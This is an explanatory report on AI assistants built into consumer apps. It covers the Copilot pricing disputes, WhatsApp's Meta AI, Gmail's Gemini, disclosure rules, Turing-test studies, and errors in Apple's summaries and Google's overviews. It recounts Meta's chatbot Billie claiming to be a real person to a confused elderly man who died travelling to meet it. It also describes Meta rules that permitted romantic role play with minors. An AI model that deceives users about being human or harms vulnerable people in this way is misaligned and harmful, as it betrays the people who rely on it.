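Microsoft is contesting the lawsuit despite the apology. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, sets out the company's defence. Microsoft accepts that the two emails and the blog post left out the Classic plans. It argues that subscribers expect software to gain new features, so Copilot was part of what they had already signed up for. It calls Classic a "retention offer", a temporary deal for customers who are about to leave, and says the plan would receive no further AI updates and would eventually end. Microsoft also notes that its emails told people how to manage or cancel a subscription, and that another blog post, in January 2025, mentioned Classic.

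The argument about subscriptions explains why Microsoft could add Copilot better than it explains why a message about customers' options left out the cheapest one. The January post would have helped only subscribers who read Microsoft's blog. Maddocks expects the company to have a difficult task because Australian courts look at the overall impression a message gives an ordinary reader. The court had not ruled when Maddocks published its analysis on 20 July 2026, and no judgment appears to have followed. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit Microsoft gained, or, if the court can't work out that benefit, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover over the period.

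Microsoft won a case about emails in the same court in November 2026, but it was unrelated to Copilot. *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft* (Carolino, 2026) reported that a man had sued over three emails from his correspondence with the company about a browser-security idea. The judge dismissed his claim because he had no reasonable prospect of proving that the emails were misleading. The ruling is not evidence of what 2.7 million subscribers understood from a renewal notice.

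Two European regulators are now looking at the same price rise. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened a case on 26 June, saying that Microsoft had given customers information in fragments and seemed to have moved them to a more expensive plan by default unless they withdrew. It said the way Microsoft communicated the change may also have been an "aggressive practice", which in consumer law means conduct that unduly restricts a customer's freedom to choose. That goes further than the Australian case, which alleges that Microsoft's messages were false or misleading.

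Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its investigation into Microsoft on 27 July and announced it two days later. The regulator has made no finding and plans its next update by the end of the year (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026). In the UK, the annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without, but Microsoft has stopped offering the version without Copilot, called Classic, to new customers (Stanciuc, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, 2026). The CMA is relying on existing consumer law, because new British rules on subscription contracts won't take effect until spring 2027, according to the law firm TLT.

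These cases are about money, but the way Microsoft presented the change also affects safety. Since January 2025, subscribers have been able to turn Copilot off and stay on the more expensive plan. People who worried about its mistakes or its access to their files could avoid the assistant, but would still pay for it unless they found the Classic plan, which has no AI. Bundling also gives Microsoft a financial reason to make that plan hard to find.

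### The Meta AI button in WhatsApp

Meta AI is free in WhatsApp and appears as a blue circle in the corner of the chat screen. WhatsApp called the feature "entirely optional", according to the BBC's *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off*, and compared the circle to other permanent parts of the app, such as channels and status updates. Kris Shrishak, an adviser on AI and privacy, told the BBC that "No one should be forced to use AI" and accused Meta of exploiting its existing market.

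WhatsApp says its chatbot can read only the messages that people share with it. The chatbot also can't give false answers to people who don't use it, whereas an automatic summary can mislead someone who never asked for it. But WhatsApp has put the assistant in the search bar, labelled "Ask Meta AI or Search", so someone looking for an old message could ask the chatbot by accident.

Meta could probably add an off switch for WhatsApp's AI shortcut easily. In November 2023, some Android users testing an early version of WhatsApp had a setting that removed the shortcut, according to the technology site SamMobile. WhatsApp also lets people turn off suggested replies and AI message summaries. Individual chats have a partial control called Advanced Chat Privacy, which the EFF, a digital rights group, says can help keep messages from accidentally reaching Meta AI, but by default anyone in the chat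 can turn it off.

Competition regulators became interested in the button because of WhatsApp's size. In July 2025 Italy opened a case about Meta's decision to build its assistant into the app and display it more prominently than rival services (Italian Competition Authority, *Meta AI*, 2025). The legal theory is tying, in which a dominant company uses one product to push another. Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp* notes that the European Commission, the EU's competition enforcer, has already rejected the kind of defence most obviously open to Meta, that nobody has to use the chatbot. In an earlier decision about Facebook Marketplace, the Commission held that coercion can exist even when customers don't have to use the tied product.

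The dispute then moved from the button to rival assistants' access to WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its business terms to keep rival general-purpose assistants out of the app. In December Italy ordered Meta to suspend those terms, and the European Commission opened its own case. Meta let rivals back in the following March for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days and maintain it until the investigation ends, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta called this regulatory overreach and said it would appeal.

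The order lets a WhatsApp user in the EU choose a different assistant. It doesn't help someone who wants no assistant, because Meta can keep its button where it is. The Commission is still investigating all parts of the case, so its final decision could require more. But competition law may never require an off switch, because it is meant to let rival companies compete.

### Gemini in Gmail

In November 2025, Gmail users brought a proposed class action, *Thele v. Google*, in a federal court in California. The complaint alleges that in October Google secretly turned on its Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet, where users had previously chosen whether to turn it on. It relies on a 1967 California law that forbids recording confidential communications without everyone's consent. Later that month, Google told The Verge that many similar reports online were misleading, that it had "not changed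 anyone's settings", and that Gmail's smart features had existed for many years.

Users could reasonably complain even if Google's statement is accurate. The "Smart features" setting covers both older conveniences, such as adding a meeting to the calendar when an invitation arrives, and newer functions that use a language model. Someone who left the setting on years ago for the calendar feature may now have an assistant that reads their mail, because their consent to a small feature was carried over to a much larger one.

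Kaspersky calls Google's smart features setting "all-or-nothing" because users who turn off the AI also lose the calendar entries. Google leaves smart features off by default in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan, so the product can evidently work as an opt-in.

### Off switches and fewer buttons

Firefox 148, which Mozilla released in February 2026, added a single control labelled "Block AI enhancements" that turns off all of the browser's AI features. Mozilla said that the control also covers AI features it adds later and that the user's choice survives updates. This keeps features from coming back after users turn them off, which a separate switch for each feature can't do. Mozilla had less to lose from offering such a control than its larger rivals did, since Firefox has no chatbot of its own to promote.

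A single switch that blocks every AI feature can also remove ones the user wants to keep. In Firefox, it disables web page translation, which uses a small model that runs on the user's own computer. Mozilla therefore lets people make separate choices about local models and about which company's chatbot appears in the sidebar.

Microsoft has reduced the number of places where Windows offers Copilot. In March 2026 Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows, promised to cut "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with apps such as Notepad, Photos and the Snipping Tool. Before such changes, anyone who wanted to avoid AI in Windows had to deal with each app separately. Kaspersky's guide listed a separate switch for Notepad but no official way to turn off the AI in Paint.

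These two remedies help different people. An off switch gives full control to users who already know what they want and will look for the setting, but if only 5% of users open the settings, the other 95% keep the company's defaults. Removing a needless button changes the app for everyone, but the company decides which buttons are needless and can reverse that decision in the next update. Neither company appears to have published figures on how many people these changes affected.

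### When a default protects people

That most people never change their settings is also the best argument for switching some features on. Spool found that Word's autosave, which protects people from losing their work, was off by default in the version he studied. Users told him they assumed Microsoft had a good reason for this. In fact a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros to save time, so many people who would have wanted autosave went without it.

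Some AI features protect people. Chrome, for example, uses a model on the user's device to help spot phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The people who most need this protection are unlikely to look for it in a menu, so an opt-in rule for everything labelled "AI" would leave them exposed. A guide that tells readers to turn off every setting with "AI" in its name might do the same.

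A user who sees a mistaken phishing warning can usually continue to the page, but someone who reads an email summary that leaves out a deadline may never open the message and find out. Turning a feature on by default is easier to justify when people can notice and undo its mistakes, and when it neither sends data elsewhere nor acts on the user's behalf. Before setting a default, companies could ask a random sample of users to choose with neither option preselected, as in the organ donation experiment, and see what most of them want. Companies that already test interface changes on millions of people could do this with little extra work.

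### Asking again every year

Regulators can use a similar tool, the choice screen, which makes people pick a service before they continue. On 23 September 2026 the CMA proposed that Google show one whenever someone in the UK sets up an Android phone or first opens Chrome, and again every year. Stan (2026), in *UK regulator toughens Google choice screen proposals as AI assistants rise*, reported that the list would have to include AI assistants as well as search engines, if they meet technical and security criteria. Google had argued in March that yearly screens would annoy people and suggested a permanent switch in the phone's settings instead. The CMA kept the yearly prompt and expects to make a final decision by the end of 2026.

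Google is probably right that some people will find the screen irritating, and people who see too many prompts learn to dismiss them without reading. But Google's suggestion depends on users opening the settings, which few do. Asking every year also suits AI products better than asking once at setup, because an assistant may gain new abilities within months.

Experience with search engines suggests that the prompt would change few people's choices. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with computer users in the United States. Requiring people to choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. Of the Google users who were paid to try Bing for two weeks, a third preferred to keep it. In another group, the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing, and many people never changed it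 back. Most people who see a choice screen will probably pick the name they know, and the default will continue to influence them more than the prompt does.

The CMA's screen would also let people choose a search service but not whether to get generated answers. Someone who chose Google would still see AI Overviews above the results. A prompt for embedded assistants would have to ask users whether to keep the assistant on, explain what it can read and do, and, if they decline, not ask again until the following year. For a paid product, the natural time to ask is in the renewal notice, which could list the plans with and without AI next to their prices. Microsoft already sends such a notice shortly before it takes payment, so it could have included the Classic plan by adding one line.

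## Whether users know they are dealing with a model

An off switch or a yearly prompt helps only people who realise that a feature is AI. Users of a host app may chat with a model and take it for a human, or read a model's text and assume that the company's staff or another user wrote it. They may also get a message from a friend without knowing that the friend's assistant composed it.

### Cues that suggest a person

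Messenger users have learned that a name and photo in the chat list belong to someone they can talk to, and that animated dots mean this person is typing. A company that adds a bot as a contact, as Snap did with My AI, usually shows it like any other contact, with the same cues. For a bot, the dots mean only that the model is still producing text or that the company has added a delay.

The layout of an AI summary can mislead readers about who wrote it. The summary may appear in the app's own typeface, in a place where readers expect information from the app or the sender's words. If the summary is wrong, they may blame the sender.

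A message that a friend's assistant wrote arrives under the friend's name and picture, and it may look the same to the recipient as one the friend wrote. If the friend copied the text from another program, the messaging app has no record that a model was involved.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

On 25 March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a woman he had met on Facebook Messenger, who was actually a Meta chatbot called Big sis Billie. Hurrying through the dark to catch a train, he fell and injured his head and neck, and he died three days later. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reported this for Reuters from interviews with the family and the full chat transcript.

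Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017, and his family said he never regained his mental focus. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and waiting for a dementia screening. Facebook was his main social outlet apart from his wife and children.

Meta introduced Billie in 2023 as one of 28 AI characters, with the face of the television personality Kendall Jenner. It deleted those characters within a year but kept a version of Billie with a different picture. Wongbandue's first message to it was the letter "T", apparently a typing error. The bot's messages soon became flirtatious. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. When the bot proposed meeting in person, he asked it repeatedly whether it was real. It answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

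His wife thought someone was luring him to the city to rob him. She and their daughter tried to talk him out of going, and his wife hid his phone. The family didn't find the conversation until the day after his fall. It was at the top of his Messenger inbox, above his chats with relatives and friends.

Meta opened the chat with a warning that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, but the bot's first few texts pushed the warning off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the bot's name in small type. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the bot's profile picture.

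Nobody can know whether a better label would have kept Wongbandue at home, since his illness might have made any label hard to understand or remember. But he asked whether Billie was real, so he had doubts that a truthful answer could have confirmed. His daughter believes a truthful answer would probably have stopped him from going. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta characters were still suggesting meetings and claiming to be real people.

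### Meta's internal rules

Reuters also obtained *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a document of more than 200 pages that defined which chatbot answers Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. It placed no restriction on bots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users, and it did not require bots to give accurate information.

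The rules on minors caused the greater outcry. Horwitz reported that they allowed bots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though they forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and, after Reuters asked about it, removed the passages allowing romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. At that point the rules still let bots give false information and conduct romantic role play with adults. Meta declined to publish the revised version.

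The pressure since then has mostly been about children. Senator Edward Markey warned Meta about teenagers and chatbots in 2023, and in a later letter urged the company to keep minors off its chatbots altogether. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and Snap, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls.

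None of these steps would have protected a 76-year-old man. Older users received more attention in July 2026, when the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) released letters to chatbot companies about ageing users. The letters cited the Reuters report.

### Tests of whether people can tell

Wongbandue was ill, but healthy people also mistake models for humans. The usual way to measure this is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and then says which is which. Someone who guesses at random will be right half the time.

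Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 games of the test with 126 students and 158 online workers. Each game lasted up to five minutes and took place on a screen that resembled a messaging app. Some models received background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

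| Machine | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the human in almost three out of four games when it was given a persona. In a further study with 15-minute conversations, they picked the newer GPT-5 in 59% of games, so the extra time did not make them reliable. Their age, knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots had no consistent effect on their accuracy.

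The same GPT-4.5 model passed for human twice as often with a persona as without one. In an embedded assistant, the company would put the persona instruction in the system prompt, so it has a lot of control over whether its assistant passes for human. An ordinary office assistant, which is not told to pretend, would probably fool fewer people than the table suggests. A character such as Billie might fool more, because Messenger users are not warned that they may be talking to a machine, whereas the interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine and could compare them side by side.

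People also look for the wrong signs. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a test in Finnish, expecting the model to do worse in a language with less training data. Of 36 final verdicts on ChatGPT 5.2, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest ability to spot the model, but it clearly showed that judges misread colloquial language. They mentioned it in 23 assessments, each time as a sign of a human, and were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six.

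People have done better in other tests. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), which used group chats, human accuracy was between 64% and 74%, depending on the model. The AI participants' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans', which may have helped people identify them. Jones and Bergen capped messages at 300 characters, and the Finnish researchers told the model how long to make its answers. A company can likewise remove length as a clue with one line in the system prompt.

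Voice was still harder to fake than text in early 2026. None of the speech systems in *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed the Turing test. Participants most familiar with AI identified speakers correctly 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar, but Jones and Bergen found no such pattern in their text experiments.

There is less evidence about text whose author the reader can't question. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), readers saw a human discussion thread next to an AI-generated one and picked the human thread 61% of the time. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), participants read profiles of the kind used for dating, job hunting and renting out rooms. They correctly identified whether the author was human or AI 50 to 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. A profile is closer than a discussion thread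 to what a friend's AI assistant might write, but the models in the profile study are now several generations old.

### Whether people notice labels

If people can't recognise a model from its writing, someone needs to tell them. Companies have long used a similar label to mark articles that are advertisements. In *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans showed 242 people a labelled paid advertisement written like a news article. Only 17 recognised it as advertising. More people noticed the label in the middle of the article than at the top, where designers usually put it. These readers weren't using AI, but they had come for the content and ignored what surrounded it, and users may have overlooked the small "AI" under Billie's name for the same reason.

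Repeating a notice doesn't fully solve the problem because people stop looking at things they have seen before. Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply on the second viewing and kept falling. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. A company could vary its AI notices similarly, but this would make the app more distracting.

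### What a notice does to behaviour

*Machines vs. Humans*, a field experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019), is the best-known evidence that telling customers they are talking to a bot reduces sales. A financial company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a person or a voice chatbot. When the bot did not say it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the same bot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by about 80%. These customers cut the call short and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

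That experiment predates today's chatbots, and customers who hung up on a machine in 2019 might listen to one now. It also involved unrequested sales calls, which people often look for an excuse to end. The 80% fall is therefore a poor forecast for an assistant that users open themselves, but it explains why a company might prefer a small label.

More recent experiments tend to find smaller effects. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested news headlines on almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made readers rate headlines as less accurate and less willing to share them, but the effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. The AI label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, so it didn't make readers better at telling them apart.

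Labeling a message as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the text and others that a human expert had, and they named no author for the rest. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, yet the arguments shifted all three groups' views by about the same amount. Telling people that they are reading a model's output respects their right to know, but it can't be relied on to protect them from bad advice.

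Telling users that they are dealing with a model has mixed effects on personal conversations. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that people who described a difficult situation felt better understood after an AI-written reply than after a human one, but felt less understood if they learned that AI had written it. A notice can therefore reduce the comfort people get from a reply. It can also make people more open. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas and colleagues had people talk about their health to an animated interviewer. Those who believed that software alone controlled it were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who thought a person was operating it. That openness is also a privacy risk when a company stores conversations or uses them for advertising, as Snap does.

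Telling friends or colleagues that a message was written with an assistant can make them trust the sender less. Schilke and Reimann (2025) reported 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma*, in which people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI in their work. People who disclosed it themselves lost less trust than those exposed by someone else. Senders still have a reason to say nothing and hope nobody finds out, so voluntary labels on assisted messages will probably be rare.

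### The EU's disclosure rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, so for My AI that would be Snap, not OpenAI. The notice must appear by the first interaction and be easy to distinguish from the rest of the screen. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

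The duty doesn't apply when the use of AI is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", so owners of host apps largely can't rely on the public's familiarity with chatbots. Under the guidelines, providers should consider everyone likely to use the system, including children, older people and people with disabilities. A coding tool sold only to professional developers qualifies for the exception, but a chatbot in an online platform does not if users may take its replies for a human's.

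A bot inside a messenger easily fails this test because the general public can reach it and it appears where people expect to find other people. Billie, with its human name, photo and talk of blushing, would be an extreme example. The "Ask Meta AI" box in WhatsApp is less clear-cut, because its name includes "AI" and users have to open it. But the Commission says that a provider can't rely on the exception if vulnerable members of the public may use the system, so Meta would still need a clear notice. Calling the system an "assistant" or adding a line to the terms of service isn't enough.

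The guidelines also require a bot to answer honestly when someone asks what it is, and they require further disclosure when a user seems confused. Billie's claim to be real would clearly breach this. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The duty in Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act to tell people that they are talking to AI covers two-way exchanges, so it probably doesn't apply to a summary that a user can read but not reply to. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, but a reader may never see that mark. In 2026, lawmakers amended the Act to give systems already on the market until 2 December to add this marking (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The amendment did not delay the Article 50(1) duty.

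If someone reads an AI-suggested reply and presses send, the Commission treats that person as the author, and Article 50(1) doesn't require the app to notify the recipient. If an AI agent writes and sends the message itself, it must disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for. Many office and email programs offer both functions, and the recipient can't tell from the text which one the sender used.

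### State laws in the United States

In the United States, the rules vary by state. California's older bot law, in force since 2019, forbids passing a bot off as human to sell people something or influence their vote. It would not have helped Wongbandue, because Billie wasn't being used for either purpose.

California's newer law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. The operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the bot was human. For users it knows are minors, it must always disclose that the bot is AI and, by default, remind them of this at least every three hours and suggest a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity,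 so it would cover Billie but probably not a panel that edits spreadsheets.

California requires a notice for adults only where people would otherwise be misled, while the EU requires one unless it is obvious that users are dealing with an AI. The difference matters most in doubtful cases, because an EU provider that gives no notice has to show that its users would have known.

New York requires companion bots to notify users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Maine requires businesses to disclose a chatbot if it could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. In Utah, a business must disclose its use of generative AI in a consumer transaction if the customer clearly asks, and members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked in high-risk conversations. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents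 Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*, reported that New York and California enacted further child-safety laws on AI in October 2026.

### Choosing a form of notice

A company that wants to be honest with users still has to decide when and how often to tell them they are dealing with a model. A label shown once, at the start, interrupts people least. The Commission considers one prominent notice sufficient in most cases. But users may dismiss the notice without reading it or forget it by the time they return weeks later, and in a chat window new messages soon push it out of sight.

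A permanent label next to the bot's name stays visible as the conversation scrolls, so users can check it whenever they have doubts. People will get used to it, so its size and surroundings matter. A company could make the label as prominent as the name and avoid giving bots marks of authenticity such as Meta's blue check. It could also give bots differently shaped profile pictures or a separate section of the inbox, which would remove some misleading cues rather than correct them with text.

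Repeated reminders suit long, emotional conversations, in which a user who knows the bot is a model may gradually stop thinking of it as one. A fixed timer is a crude way to deliver them. Wongbandue's exchange with Billie was about a thousand words, so a reminder after three hours of continuous chat would probably never have appeared. A reminder triggered by something said in the chat, such as a proposal to meet or a mention of confusion, would have come at a more useful moment. It would also appear less often in harmless chats, so people would be less likely to learn to ignore it.

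An assistant that truthfully says it is a model when asked informs users when they want to know, without interrupting anyone who doesn't ask. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, where the models were instructed to pass as human, interrogators asked directly in 19% of games. But someone who is completely fooled has no reason to ask. In role play, a user who has asked a bot to play a detective may want it to stay in character, and a blunt reply would spoil the game. Even so, briefly breaking from the story seems better than risking the harm a false answer can cause.

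The rule is also unusually easy to check before release. Testers can ask the finished bot whether it is human in thousands of ways, including late in a romantic conversation and with the misspellings a confused user might make, and count the false answers. A company that combined this rule with a prominent permanent label would inform both users who have doubts and many who don't, and could save reminders for riskier conversations.

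Summaries need a different kind of disclosure because users don't converse with them. An app can label a summary as AI-written and put a link to the original beside it so that readers can check it. For messages between people, usually only the sending app can detect that a model was involved. That app could label messages that an assistant sends on its own but not lightly edited ones, because recipients would soon learn nothing from labels that appeared on every message with a corrected comma.

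## Trust carried over from the host app

A reader can know that a model wrote a summary and still believe it because it appears in an app they trust. This trust is usually sensible, since nobody can test every new feature and an established company has a reputation to protect. But it is based on experience with the app's older features, which fail in different ways than a model does.

Years of using the host app don't prepare people for the way its AI assistant can go wrong. A search index may leave out a good page or rank a poor one too high, but the searcher can see which site each result comes from. A mistaken news alert goes to every subscriber at once, so someone is likely to notice it quickly. A company's help page can be out of date, but every customer reads the same text and staff can correct it once. An AI assistant writes a new answer each time, so two people with the same question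 may get different answers and never find out.

### Trust and over-reliance in experiments

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with a system's output. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a comparison of tools for judging AI answers, uses this distinction. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, but people can also mistakenly ignore good answers.

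Few experiments appear to have tested directly whether trust in an app spreads to the assistant inside it. A direct test could show people identical answers under a familiar brand and an unfamiliar one. The nearest evidence is about trust in AI generally. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), summaries that stressed an issue's benefits clearly shifted the views only of participants whose trust in AI was above a certain level. Moving such a summary from the middle of the results to the top seemed to make it more persuasive to the most trusting participants, but that result was borderline (p = 0.078). Position made no such difference for summaries that stressed harms.

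The evidence on over-reliance is stronger. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about videos with an AI's help. Accurate help can make this work faster and better. But when the AI gave false but plausible answers, up to 51.3% of participants accepted them without checking the video, with the highest rate for long videos, which take the most effort to check. Participants' confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether the answers were true or false.

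*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews controlled experiments in which people using a language model were about as accurate on average as people using web search. The average doesn't show how people do when the model is wrong. In one study in the review, people answering medical questions checked facts much less when they had access to AI, and did worse. In another, people trusted ChatGPT more than Google even though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent.

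### Apple's news summaries

Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the UK in December 2024. One feature combines several alerts from the same app into a single short notification on the iPhone's lock screen. That week the BBC sent an alert saying that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had had an angry outburst outside court. Apple's summary appeared under the name BBC News and included the false headline "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". The rest of the notification, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate, so a reader who knew those stories had some reason to believe the false one.

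The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment publicly. A similar error had appeared in November, when a journalist posted a screenshot of a summary of New York Times alerts that read "Netanyahu arrested". The International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. On 3 January 2025 BBC readers received an Apple summary stating that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before the final. Another falsely stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

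Apple first responded formally on 6 January. The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* reported that Apple said the summaries were optional and still in beta, and that an update would make clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, objected that a label "just transfers the responsibility to users". That description is fair, because the summaries already carried a small icon and a clearer label would not have made them more accurate.

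Later that month Apple switched off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, starting with test versions of its next software update. For other apps it put the summaries in italics, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta* adds that Apple introduced a notice about unexpected results, shown when people first turned the feature on, and a way to turn summaries off from the lock screen.

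Apple brought back news summaries in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and now let users choose which categories of app to include. News summaries appeared in italics under the words "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", and users could still report errors, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). People who selected news saw a red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." No other category had one, according to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*. SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26* reports that the warning remained in the finished release. Apple said it had improved the summaries but does not appear to have published an error rate from before or after the suspension.

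Readers had two reasons to trust the false headlines. The headlines appeared on the lock screen, where people are used to Apple's software passing on what an app has sent, and they had the BBC's name and logo beside them. But Apple's software wrote the text after the BBC had sent its alert, so no BBC editor could check it. The BBC risked losing readers' trust over a sentence it had not written, and it could not switch the feature off for them.

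### Google's answers about health

Trust works differently with Google's AI Overviews, because Google provides both the search page and the answer. In May 2024, soon after Google launched them widely, some Overviews included advice to put glue on pizza to make the cheese stick and to eat one rock a day. Google called these isolated examples. The advice was so absurd that few readers would have followed it.

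The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (January 2026) reported errors that an ordinary reader would struggle to spot. One of Google's AI overviews advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the standard advice and could raise patients' risk of dying, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Another listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, found that the same search produced different summaries at different times, drawn from different sources.

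Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the overviews linked to reputable sources. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) also reports Google's claim that the overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a passage from a web page. Even if that is right, an overview is harder to judge, because a snippet quotes one site and names it, while an overview merges several sites into new text.

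Google removed some of the health summaries within about ten days. Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that the errors included false information about liver function tests that experts called "dangerous" and "alarming".

### How accurate the overviews are

A few newspaper examples can't show how often a product is wrong. At the request of The New York Times, Oumi, an AI company that builds tools for detecting unsupported claims, measured the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. It ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. The overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved them to a newer model, Gemini 3.

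Oumi also checked every statement in the overviews against the passages they cited. Only 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported. The newer model's overviews were more accurate than the older model's but harder to check, because the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

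Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi used language models as judges and checked only a small sample of their verdicts by hand. It also compared each statement only with the passage that Google linked to, so a fact elsewhere on the page could have counted as unsupported. That may partly explain why *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found a much lower rate of unsupported claims. In results for 55,393 queries collected in March and April 2026, cited pages failed to support 11.0% of 98,020 claims, compared with about a third in Oumi's test. Neither figure is a general error rate, because the two tests used different queries and an unsupported claim can still be true.

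Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, from which Search Engine Land calculated that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. This assumes that every search produces an overview and that ordinary questions are as hard as SimpleQA's. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that about 18% of searches produced an overview in March 2025. At that share and Oumi's error rate, about 9 million answers an hour would be wrong.

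The same Pew Research Center researchers tracked the browsing of 900 US adults for that month. When a page had an overview, people clicked one of the first three sources it cited on about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one.

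These figures aren't proof that the overviews caused the difference, although it remained after the researchers accounted for query type and each person's habits. Someone who leaves after reading a correct answer has saved time, but the 1% is still a poor sign for a feature whose owner says people can check the sources themselves.

### Who is responsible when people rely on an answer

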